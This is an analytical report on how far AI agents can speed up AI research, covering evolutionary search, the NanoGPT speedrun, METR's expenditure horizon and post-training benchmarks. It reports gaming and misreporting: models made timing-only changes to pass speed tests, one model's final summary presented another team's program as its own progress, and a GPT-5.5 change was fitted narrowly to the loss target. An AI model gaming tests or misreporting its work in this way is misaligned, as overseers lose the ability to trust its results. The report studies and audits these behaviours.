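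Fulcrum had also lengthened airbench's training to 10.5 passes to give it some slack. Results vary from run to run, so a program that only just reaches 94% sometimes falls below it, and in early trials this led models to waste effort repairing a baseline that wasn't broken. In every run, Opus and GPT-5.5 cut the training back to between 9.0 and 9.75 passes. Some of the measured improvement therefore came from removing slack that Fulcrum had added. Fulcrum attributes most of these models' gains to the cut, but 7% to 14% fewer passes can explain only part of a gain of about 23%.

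Specification gaming also distorted the results. All three models made changes that lowered the measured time without making training more efficient, and Fable did so most often and most ingeniously. Fulcrum audited Fable's best solution, removed these changes and timed the remaining program 200 times to arrive at the 7.6% figure. Roughly two-thirds of Fable's measured gain was therefore not a real improvement to the component.

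Fable's messages suggest that it could tell the difference. It reserved the word "genuine" for changes that made training faster, and it often tried the other kind only after it had said it was finished and the scaffold had prompted it to continue. But its reports were unreliable about where the gains came from. In one run, Fable made essentially no real progress, yet in its final summary it presented major parts of Hiverge's program as steps in its own work.

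Gaming can make design skill appear to rise faster with capability than it does, because a more capable model may be better both at improving the component and at finding weaknesses in the test. Careful auditing can correct this, but it takes skilled human work, and the auditors may miss the cleverest cases. Fulcrum expects the problem to be worse in long research projects, because it is much harder to write tests for them that only real progress can pass.

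### Memorised solutions and small samples

Fulcrum found that giving every model the same simple, slow program to improve would partly test their memories. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised the whole airbench program, and Fable had memorised Hiverge's. From an easy start, Fable could have reached 1.98 seconds and the others 2.59 without designing anything. This would have looked like a strong link between capability and design skill, when the difference came from which programs had appeared in each model's training data.

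Starting from the record removes most of this advantage, because a model gains nothing by reproducing a program it already has. Opus and GPT-5.5 may still have remembered some of Hiverge's ideas and used them to improve airbench. Known techniques such as progressive resizing also come from training data, but applying them to a new program is a normal part of research and can fairly count as design skill.

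AgentNAS instead hides what the task is, which makes it harder for the language model to recall a published solution. When AgentNAS removed the descriptions from seven of its tasks, the model fully identified only the chess data, although it nearly identified the Language data too. But this works only for unfamiliar data, and a capable model would probably recognise CIFAR-10 because it is so widely used.

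The fifteen runs suggest that Fable did behave differently. Four runs tried progressive resizing, and all four were among Fable's five. If every run had been equally likely to try it, the chance of this happening would be about 0.4%, though this calculation ignores the different starting programs, which may have affected what the models tried. But the contest included only three models, and two of them did not improve the record. Their scores of zero don't show how close Opus 4.8 came to succeeding, or which of the two was the better designer. Because only one model scored above zero, the results can't be used to estimate how improvement changes with capability.

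## How much depends on the search procedure and special training?

How well an agent improves a component depends only partly on its language model. The scaffold determines what the model sees and what it may change, the budget determines how often it can try, and extra training can prepare a fairly weak model for one kind of job. Several studies found large gains from changing one of these while keeping the model fixed. Stronger models also seem to do better when everything else stays the same, but few researchers have tested this cleanly.

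### The evolutionary loop

DeepMind introduced one of the most widely copied search procedures with FunSearch in 2023 and extended it in AlphaEvolve. It resembles the search that found AmoebaNet, except that a language model writes the changes instead of a random rule. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats five steps:

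1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other good programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the person has provided.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent program.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty, stopping early if the results are poor.
5. It stores the program and its score in the database, which favours high scores but also preserves variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.

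In one illustration, the component is an image classifier with three blocks of layers. The language model is given the classifier's code and accuracy, then proposes six blocks and a training method that discourages large weights.

Because the tests catch bad suggestions, a mistake wastes only one attempt, and a weak model can make up for its mistakes by trying more often. Suppose one edit in 100,000 from a small model is a breakthrough, compared with one in 100 from a large model. A million attempts with the small model and a thousand with the large one would each produce ten breakthroughs on average. The better model for a fixed budget therefore depends on the price of an attempt as well as the quality of the ideas.

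FunSearch used small language models trained on code, took millions of samples from them, and changed a single function of at most 20 lines. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch didn't benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, can rewrite hundreds of lines, and benefits from stronger models. This fits the idea that general capability matters more when the designer has more freedom. But AlphaEvolve also has richer prompts and can spend hours testing a program, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

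### A weaker model in the same loop

AlphaEvolve normally combines two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one. Novikov and colleagues tested the system on finding ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. When they replaced the two models with a single small one and left the rest of the system unchanged, it did worse on average over three runs.

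Removing or restricting other parts of the system also made the results significantly worse, so the base model was one of several things that mattered. In one version, the researchers removed the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time. In others, they left out the background information or allowed changes to only one function.

Novikov and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve performs "increasingly better" as the underlying model improves. The experiment supports the view that stronger models do better, but two settings can't show how steeply performance rises with capability. The full system also draws on two models, so some of its advantage may come from more varied ideas rather than greater capability.

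There are few other clean comparisons. FairNAD also did better with a larger model, but the AgentNAS comparison of five models had too few runs to rank the models' starting designs.

### Gains in Google's own AI training

Unlike most of the systems discussed so far, AlphaEvolve has improved the training of the models it runs on. Much of training is matrix multiplication, which a specialised program called a kernel does by splitting the matrices into tiles that fit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made one important kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, including on matrix shapes that the search had not used. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

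If a 23% speedup means the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19% less time. This reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%, so the kernel would originally have accounted for about 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%. A large improvement to one component can therefore be a small improvement to the whole system, and repeating the search on the same component soon yields little further benefit.

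AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster in one configuration. An early version found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources. These results contribute to AI R&D, and the work on the tiling rule took days instead of months. They also create feedback between generations, since Gemini models helped make Gemini training cheaper. But cutting training costs by 1% makes the next model better at designing AI components only if Google uses the savings to train a more capable one.

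### How much an ordinary optimiser can do

A high final score may come from a new idea or from adjusting the numbers in an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two. They recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks from mathematics and competitive programming.

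The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks. For each program, a language model identified the numbers worth adjusting, typically six of them. Bayesian optimisation, the method used to tune AlphaGo's search, then tested 24 combinations of values. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. The largest difference was on a task about placing points in a triangle, where the full run reached a score of 0.521 and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

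A narrow optimiser could therefore have done much of the later rounds' work, probably with less compute. But the optimiser started from a program whose structure a language model had written, and a language model had also chosen what to vary. AgentNAS had a similar division of labour. If a study reports only the final score, readers could credit general capability for improvements that require very little of it.

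The language models adjusted numbers more often than they made any other kind of edit, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines of code they added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same program's lineage. Pelleriti and colleagues found this repetition with all five models, which ranged from a basic DeepSeek chat model to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a more capable model within that range didn't eliminate the repetition, but a scaffold that kept track of deleted code might.

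The search procedure can also select the wrong program. On one programming problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on hidden tests. Another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 on the same tests, even though its score had risen on the tests used during the search.

### Better scaffolds with the same model

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own scaffold while its language model stays the same. It keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code and are then tested on programming tasks. An unsigned online lesson, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, reports the improvement as 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix problems in real software.

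*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original results and reports that the improved agents also ktheir advantage with other language models, programming languages and benchmarks. The new scaffolds therefore weren't just workarounds for one model's weaknesses. If the SWE-bench figures are right, one agent can solve 2.5 times as many problems as another with the same underlying model. That makes it risky to compare models that ran in different scaffolds.

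Still, scaffolds don't always make such a difference, as the extra tools in CodeClash showed. *The Little Scientist* (2026) tested a more elaborate procedure, in which an agent filled in a worksheet to compare its predictions with the results and form its next hypothesis. The agent's reasoning looked more coherent, but its results were worse than those of a stripped-down loop.

A scaffold may add more when it supplies something the model lacks. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a task on which evolutionary search alone raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 rounds. The study identifies a shortage of good ideas as a possible bottleneck, and its system also searches the research literature, edits across several files and uses an agent to fix errors.

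### A plateau after 42 experiments

A longer case study shows what can happen when an agent gets more freedom partway through. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) asked one agent to improve a vision transformer, an image network based on attention. In this network, attention could compare channels, which record different features of the picture, but not positions in the picture. Most published advice about vision transformers concerns attention between positions, so the agent couldn't simply rely on it.

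The agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks. In each one, it made a single change, trained the network and kept the change only if accuracy improved. The table covers the experiments on CIFAR-10.

| Stage | Experiments | Changes kept | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early discoveries | 6 | 4 | 92.5% |
| Tuning the training and layout | 7 | 5 | 94.1% |
| Plateau | 29 | 6 | 95.1% |
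| After the agent's options expanded | 21 | 8 | 96.6% |

The network started at 69.7% on CIFAR-10, and the first experiment raised this to 91.1% by switching on a standard type of layer that was already available in the program's settings. This change, which the agent didn't have to invent, produced about four-fifths of the total gain.

After 42 experiments, the researchers gave the agent access to research papers and code repositories, let it change the network's code, and required it to explain how each idea related to earlier work. The language model stayed the same, but the share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. Accuracy increased by 0.07 points per experiment, about twice the rate during the plateau, and the error fell from 4.9% to 3.4%.

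This suggests that the plateau was partly a limit of the scaffold, but the researchers introduced several changes at once, in a single run, so we can't tell which one mattered. The agent had also made two code changes before the transition, so formal permission may have mattered less than the instructions or the papers. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's capability, but they can't establish that because they tested only one model. A more capable model might have escaped the plateau unaided, or it might have got stuck in the same place.

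The wider options didn't prevent later plateaus either. When the project moved to ImageNet, only two of 18 changes helped, and they raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. By then the agent could read papers and edit code, and was instructed to propose bold structural ideas. Its notes included the instruction to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it next tried another small variation on the same design.

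Part of the problem was the rule for keeping changes. Because the agent always worked from the single best network so far, it couldn't combine two changes that helped only together, or develop a promising design that was worse at first. But some of its caution seems to have come from the model. After a bold idea failed, it usually went back to small changes for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. General capability could plausibly help an agent judge when to abandon a line of research, but this study can't test that.

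Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) applies this kind of automated experimentation to language models. Its agents experiment with training nanochat, a small language model, on a single GPU. Falck and colleagues point out that scaffolds such as autoresearch and AlphaEvolve depend on a definite score to optimize. Many research tasks don't provide one.

### A small model trained to direct a large one

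Falck and colleagues trained a model to replicate published research, a task without such a score. They removed one results figure from a paper and gave an agent an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce the figure by running the experiment, usually at a smaller scale. They built 310 of these tasks from 100 papers. GPT-5.5 judged the attempts on criteria such as whether the experiment tested the paper's claim and whether the agent had cheated.

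The agent, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, trained further on 242 of the tasks. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 tasks it hadn't trained on. Its average score on these was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

Faraday can call GPT-5.5 as a tool to write and run code, so this small model did not beat larger ones on its own. The result shows that GPT-5.5 did better when directed by a specially trained small model than it did alone. The best evidence that the training helped is that the original Qwen model, with the same scaffold and tool, was the weakest agent tested. An attempt to get the same improvement by repeatedly rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions made almost no difference.

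General capability still mattered. When the researchers trained the Qwen model without a coding tool, it performed worse and its training eventually collapsed. In another test, they used a version of Faraday that had trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as its tool. When they replaced that tool with the stronger GPT-5.5, Faraday's scores on unfamiliar tasks rose without further training. This is one of the few experiments that change only the capability of a model within a research agent.

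The size of Faraday's advantage is less certain, because the researchers used the same kind of judge to train and test it. Faraday may have learned what that judge prefers as well as how to do better research. Human experts ranked Faraday above both competitors in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the researchers had chosen cases where the judge strongly favoured it. Replicating a figure requires some of the same skills as improving a component, such as planning experiments and filling in missing details, but even a perfect replication may not improve the original method.

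### Training a designer on its own designs

Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, trained a language model directly for network design, using a 7-billion-weight model that specialises in code. In each of 22 cycles, the model wrote small image networks, and a program trained each working one on CIFAR-10 for one pass through the data. If a network reached 40% accuracy and differed enough from earlier ones, the researchers added it to the language model's training examples. They then trained the model on the enlarged collection and began the next cycle.

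| Cycle | Designs that worked | Average accuracy after one pass | Best accuracy | Networks reaching 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 28.1% | 47.8% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 37.7% | 55.5% | 38.0% |
| 18 | 59.1% | 51.0% | 64.0% | 96.8% |
| 22 | 41.8% | 49.5% | 57.6% | 92.9% |

The language model became much better at this narrow design job between its first and eighteenth versions. Its size and the prompt stayed the same, so the improvement didn't come from using a larger or more general model. The study didn't include a stronger general model, so it can't show how much general capability this training could replace.

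The accuracy figures were measured after a single training pass, which favours networks that learn quickly, and these may not be the best ones after full training. Simple networks designed by people typically reach 35–45% under the same conditions, so the average design improved from clearly worse than these to somewhat better. Khalid and colleagues don't claim that the networks would beat human designs after full training.

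Unlike AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, this loop changes the weights of the language model that produces the designs. Training on its own successful designs made the model better at designing, which is closer to self-improvement than what most of the evidence shows. But progress stopped after about 18 cycles, and the share of designs that worked fell from a peak of 74.5% in cycle 14 to 41.8% at the end.

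Khalid and colleagues suggest diminishing returns and possible overfitting to the model's own output. The fixed 40% threshold probably contributed too. In the first cycle, only an unusually good 2% of the networks passed, so training on them taught the model to produce better designs. By cycle 18 almost every network passed, so the model was mostly learning to repeat what it already did. Raising the threshold as the designs improved would test this explanation.

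## How much can each generation of models speed up the training of a small language model?

Most of the components so far, such as image classifiers and poker programs, have little in common with the agents that improved them. A small language model is more similar, because the agents are language models too. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a tiny, affordable version of frontier model training and a detailed history of what people have achieved. In the most careful test on this contest, two models from 2025 failed to speed up training, and two from 2026 made it 1% to 1.5% faster. Newer models have done much better on a related contest, though without inventing a new method.

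### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants train a copy of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The clock stops when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text outside its training data. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to each token that comes next, and 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Contestants may change the architecture, the training procedure and the low-level code. Each record-setting program is public, so the next contestant can build on it.

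METR (2026) classified the first 77 NanoGPT speedrun records, which cut training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. The record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, then fell by another fifth, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

The contest is a stand-in for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The best evidence that its results can carry over to larger models is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). A contestant introduced Muon in the third record, cutting training time by 21%. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's model, later adopted it. METR warns that other tricks may work only at small scale.

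Most of the speedup came from existing techniques. In METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations made it 3.0 times faster, and inventions made it 1.6 times faster, which multiply to roughly the total speedup. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. An agent that starts from a recent record therefore faces a harder problem than contestants did in 2024, because people have already used the obvious techniques from papers and libraries.

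Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) gives the gains for three of these systems: 0.9% for Locus, 1.3% for Hiverge's system and 1.6% for Aster itself. The fourth, Station, found that the compiled code was ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but judged them similar to recent human ones. The records alone can't show how good these systems are, because failed attempts aren't recorded and nobody disclosed how much computing or human guidance the successful ones needed.

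### Results from 2024 and 2025

The first controlled tests covered a broader set of tasks. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven AI research tasks, such as speeding up a kernel. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

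The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. The human score is therefore the best result from several experts who each worked for eight hours, so it doesn't show how much one expert would gain from three more days. The agents, which used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these solutions were no better than the reference solution, but a few were excellent, including a kernel that beat those of all nine experts who tried the task.

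Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the speedrun's own history into 19 tasks. An agent receives the program behind one record and tries to match the next one. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup that it recovers:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If people cut the time from 200 to 180 seconds and the agent reaches 190, it has recovered 50% of the speedup. Without hints, agents built on DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all recovered less than 20% on average. Some agents received a description of the next improvement as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. These hints helped, but the agents still struggled to match the human result because they couldn't reliably turn the ideas they were given into faster code within their 20 attempts.

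### The expenditure horizon

Neither benchmark measures the full cost of an agent's work, including its experiments, on the same scale as the cost of human work. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that does, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human experts improve a component by the same amount. The agent achieves more than the experts for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

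Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 they spend, while a hypothetical agent that spends x dollars makes it 2% × (1 − e^(−x/1,000)) faster. The agent's gains come quickly at first but can never exceed 2%.

| Budget | Agent's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.79% | 0.20% |
| $1,000 | 1.26% | 0.40% |
| $2,500 | 1.84% | 1.00% |
| $5,000 | 1.99% | 2.00% |
| $10,000 | 2.00% | 4.00% |

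The curves cross at $4,965, which is the expenditure horizon. A sensible buyer would switch from the agent to people much earlier, at about $1,600, when the next dollar buys the same gain from either. By then the agent has produced a 1.6% gain that would have cost $4,000 in human labour, a saving of about $2,400. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to estimate.

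For an agent that gains quickly and then stops, the horizon depends almost entirely on its final gain. Halving the money the invented agent needs for each gain would raise its horizon by just $35, while raising its limit from 2% to 4% would double the horizon to nearly $10,000. In such cases the horizon is roughly the agent's final gain multiplied by the price humans pay for a 1% improvement, so that price matters a great deal.

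### The price of a 1% improvement

METR interviewed two contributors who between them had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They estimated that six of these records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how many hours each record had taken, based on the code and the surrounding discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors', so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1% speedup for records since early 2025. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

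This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The model's estimates were only weakly related to the contributors' own. For one short patch, the model's estimate was about 7 hours, but its creator had spent 40 hours on reading and experiments. The estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the two contributors reported for an average record. The research behind borrowed ideas is also left out, as are computing costs, though each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

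The price of each 1% gain stayed stable while the training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5, although one would expect it to rise as the easier ideas ran out. METR doubts that the price would stay stable over a wider range. A constant price is probably a reasonable approximation for the small gains that agents have made so far, even if the actual price isn't $2,500.

### Six runs from record 78

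METR then gave six models the program that set record 78, which took 85.56 seconds in March 2026. Each model had one run of up to five days, with 32 H100s and a budget of about $10,000 for both the model and its experiments.

Starting this late reduced the risk that models would recall the answers. In earlier runs that started from record 12, set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some of them. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them.

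Training times vary between runs, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

| Model | Gain after re-testing | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models, including GPT-5.2, also made real gains, and the lowest horizon among the four successful models was $600. At $150 an hour, the horizons of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are worth about 15 and 22 hours of human work. Neither full run was good value, since people would have charged about $3,750 for a 1.5% gain, compared with $10,000 for a run. METR blames the poor value partly on its scaffold, which gave agents constant access to so many processors that experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most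 runs.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those changes account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. Opus's best change gave more of the training schedule to the final stage, in which the small model works with longer passages, and so cut about 60 of the 1,450 training steps. GPT-5.5 measured how long each part of a training step took, then rewrote the code that feeds text to the processors. The maintainer called this the "coolest one", but described the agents' changes in general as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

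The rejected changes were closer to specification gaming. For example, GPT-5.5's program stopped training a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Freezing parts of a network late in training is a legitimate technique, but this version was fitted so closely to this target that it would probably be useless elsewhere.

### Why an agent's gains run out

If an agent can produce a 1% gain for less than a person would charge, a developer might expect to run it twice and get 2%. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while a robot picks faster but reaches only the lower ones. The share of apples left is

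λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. Agent spending appears only in the first term, so increasing it doesn't help find apples beyond the robot's reach.

Suppose there are 100 possible ways to speed up training, a model can find 30 of them, and each agent run finds 90% of those 30 that remain. The first run finds 27 and the second fewer than 3. People whose budget let them find 27 would find about 20 more if they spent the same amount again, because they can find any of the 100. A new model that can find 40 would then find about 9 more in its first run and few after that. Each generation of models therefore brings a one-time speedup, unless something else keeps adding improvements that the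 model can find.

The model also implies that the horizon depends on the starting point. Earlier human work removes high and low apples in equal proportion, so it doesn't change how the agent compares with people, but earlier work by agents removes only the low ones and shortens the horizon. Record 78 already included improvements from AI systems, and later records will probably include more. A more capable AI model tested on a later record could therefore have a shorter horizon than Opus 4.8 just because other agents had already picked more of the low apples.

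METR's runs only partly fit the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped early, as it predicts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had diminishing returns but no obvious limit, and gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. One possible reason is that discoveries can create new opportunities, as when a new optimizer brings new settings to tune. Cunningham and Shetty leave this out of the model for simplicity.

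### From zero to a few thousand dollars

The six runs support the view that later models speed up training more than earlier ones from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 made real gains in training speed, while the earlier GPT-5 did not. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also made a real gain, while the earlier Opus 4.1 did not.

They give much less information about the slope. As in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, scores of zero hide how close a model came, and no growth rate can start from zero. The horizons also change dramatically with the assumed price of human work:

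| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

Raising the human price from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon more than 27 times as long and reverses the order of the two models. At $1,000, people overtake both agents while the agents are still on their first experiments, but at the higher prices, people catch up only after the agents have made most of their gains. Those gains, about 1% and 1.5%, don't depend on the human price, so they are safer to compare across models.

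Even those come from one run per model, and the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be chance. The jump from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to their successors is less likely to be chance, because it appears in both families and held up when re-tested. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on the speedrun. If they started between these generations, some of the jump comes from practice on the speedrun rather than a rise in general capability. METR tested only agents working alone, so the results don't show how much a model would help a person directing it.

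### Later models on the main contest

There is less evidence about newer models on the original contest. A June 2026 post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* reports that the company Recursive used AI to cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That 3% gain is twice what Opus 4.8 achieved alone, but it doesn't show how much people contributed.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on a one-processor version of the speedrun. The score is the percentage by which an agent cuts the starting time, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. That score matches the drop from about 5 minutes, the time for record 12, to about 83 seconds, and the card links to record 12. METR found models reciting later improvements when they started from that record. If OpenAI's agents also start there, some of GPT-5.6's advantage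 could come from remembering more of the contest's history.

### Eighteen models on the optimizer track

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, the speedrun's optimizer track. The network and data are fixed, and contestants change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate. They aim to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes. The agents had no internet access and started at 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600.

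Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model. The table shows some of these runs and how much of the 690-step gap to the human record each one closed.

| Model | Length of best run | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.6 days | 24% | 52% |
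| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 days | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 days | 19% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.0 days | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 days | 8% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1.6 days | 7% | 7% |

The final column exaggerates some differences because some runs lasted longer than others. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising after about a day. Fable 5 and Opus 5 have almost the same ECI score. Fable 5 finished far ahead, but it also ran for three times as long. After 24 hours they were 35 steps apart, less than the 54 steps that typically separated two runs of the same model.

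Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 make a fairer comparison because they used the same scaffold and reasoning setting and ran for almost the same time. Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Kimi K3 closed 22% of the gap after a day, against 7% for K2.7 in the same scaffold. Not every successor improved. Grok 4.6 closed 10% and Grok 4.5 closed 25%, though Grok 4.6's run lasted only 14 hours. GLM 5.2 closed 20%, while GLM 5.3, one of the better builders of game-playing programs, never set a valid record. General capability predicts the broad tiers here, but it does not reliably predict which of two neighbouring models will do better.

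Almost all the models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the differences mainly to how they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after one noisy test, or blamed it for failures caused by their own code. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed changes that no longer helped, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and returning to an earlier idea in this way saved 31 steps. These habits would help in almost any experimental work, so they are a plausible way for general capability to improve design skill.

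Fable 5's gains also slowed over time. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. An agent whose gains continue for that long would probably have a much longer expenditure horizon than the agents METR measured, but nobody has published one for Fable 5, and steps can't be converted directly into seconds or dollars.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), suggests how much agents gain from other people's ideas. In May, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could read other contestants' work online, and staff intervened about 100 times. Over roughly 10,000 experiments, the agents cut training to 2,950 and 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. In August, without internet access, GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234. It also had far less computing power, so access to human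 ideas explains only part of the difference. But when Prime Intellect required the agents in the May experiment to test only new ideas, neither improved on the baseline. By August, humans had lowered their record by another 390 steps.

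## Can models train other models as well as people can?

By late 2026, the best AI agents could train a small language model for a narrow task about as well as an expert-built recipe could. Earlier in the year, the models that agents trained were mostly much worse than the official versions of the same models. In the autumn, two leading models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and neither came close.

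### What post-training changes

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. It may contain a great deal of knowledge but be awkward to use. For example, it might respond to a question with several more questions, because questions in documents often come in lists. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains it on examples of requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The controllers in architecture search were trained in much the same way.

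Post-training is closer to self-improvement than the NanoGPT speedrun, which produces a model too weak to do useful work. Post-training aims to make a language model more capable, and the models inside today's agents went through it. An agent that was good enough at post-training could therefore help build its own successor, though in most tests the agents train models much smaller than their own.

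In older tests, agents trained simpler models. MLE-bench (2024) had them train models for 75 past contests on Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later agents using an advanced scaffold reached medal level in up to 47% of these contests. But a model that wins a prediction contest usually can't do any of the agent's own work.

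### Ten hours on one processor

Rank and colleagues gave each agent a base model and asked it to improve the model's performance on a single benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor. The agent received no starter code or training data. It could use any method, but it was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the test program or submit a different model. There were 28 jobs, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with seven benchmarks.

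The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and their official post-trained versions 51.1%. For each benchmark, the last column of the table gives

share of gap closed = (agent's score − base score) / (official score − base score)

The overall average weights the benchmarks so that closing the whole gap counts equally on each.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with a better prompt | After Opus 4.6's training | Official versions | Share of gap closed |
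|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
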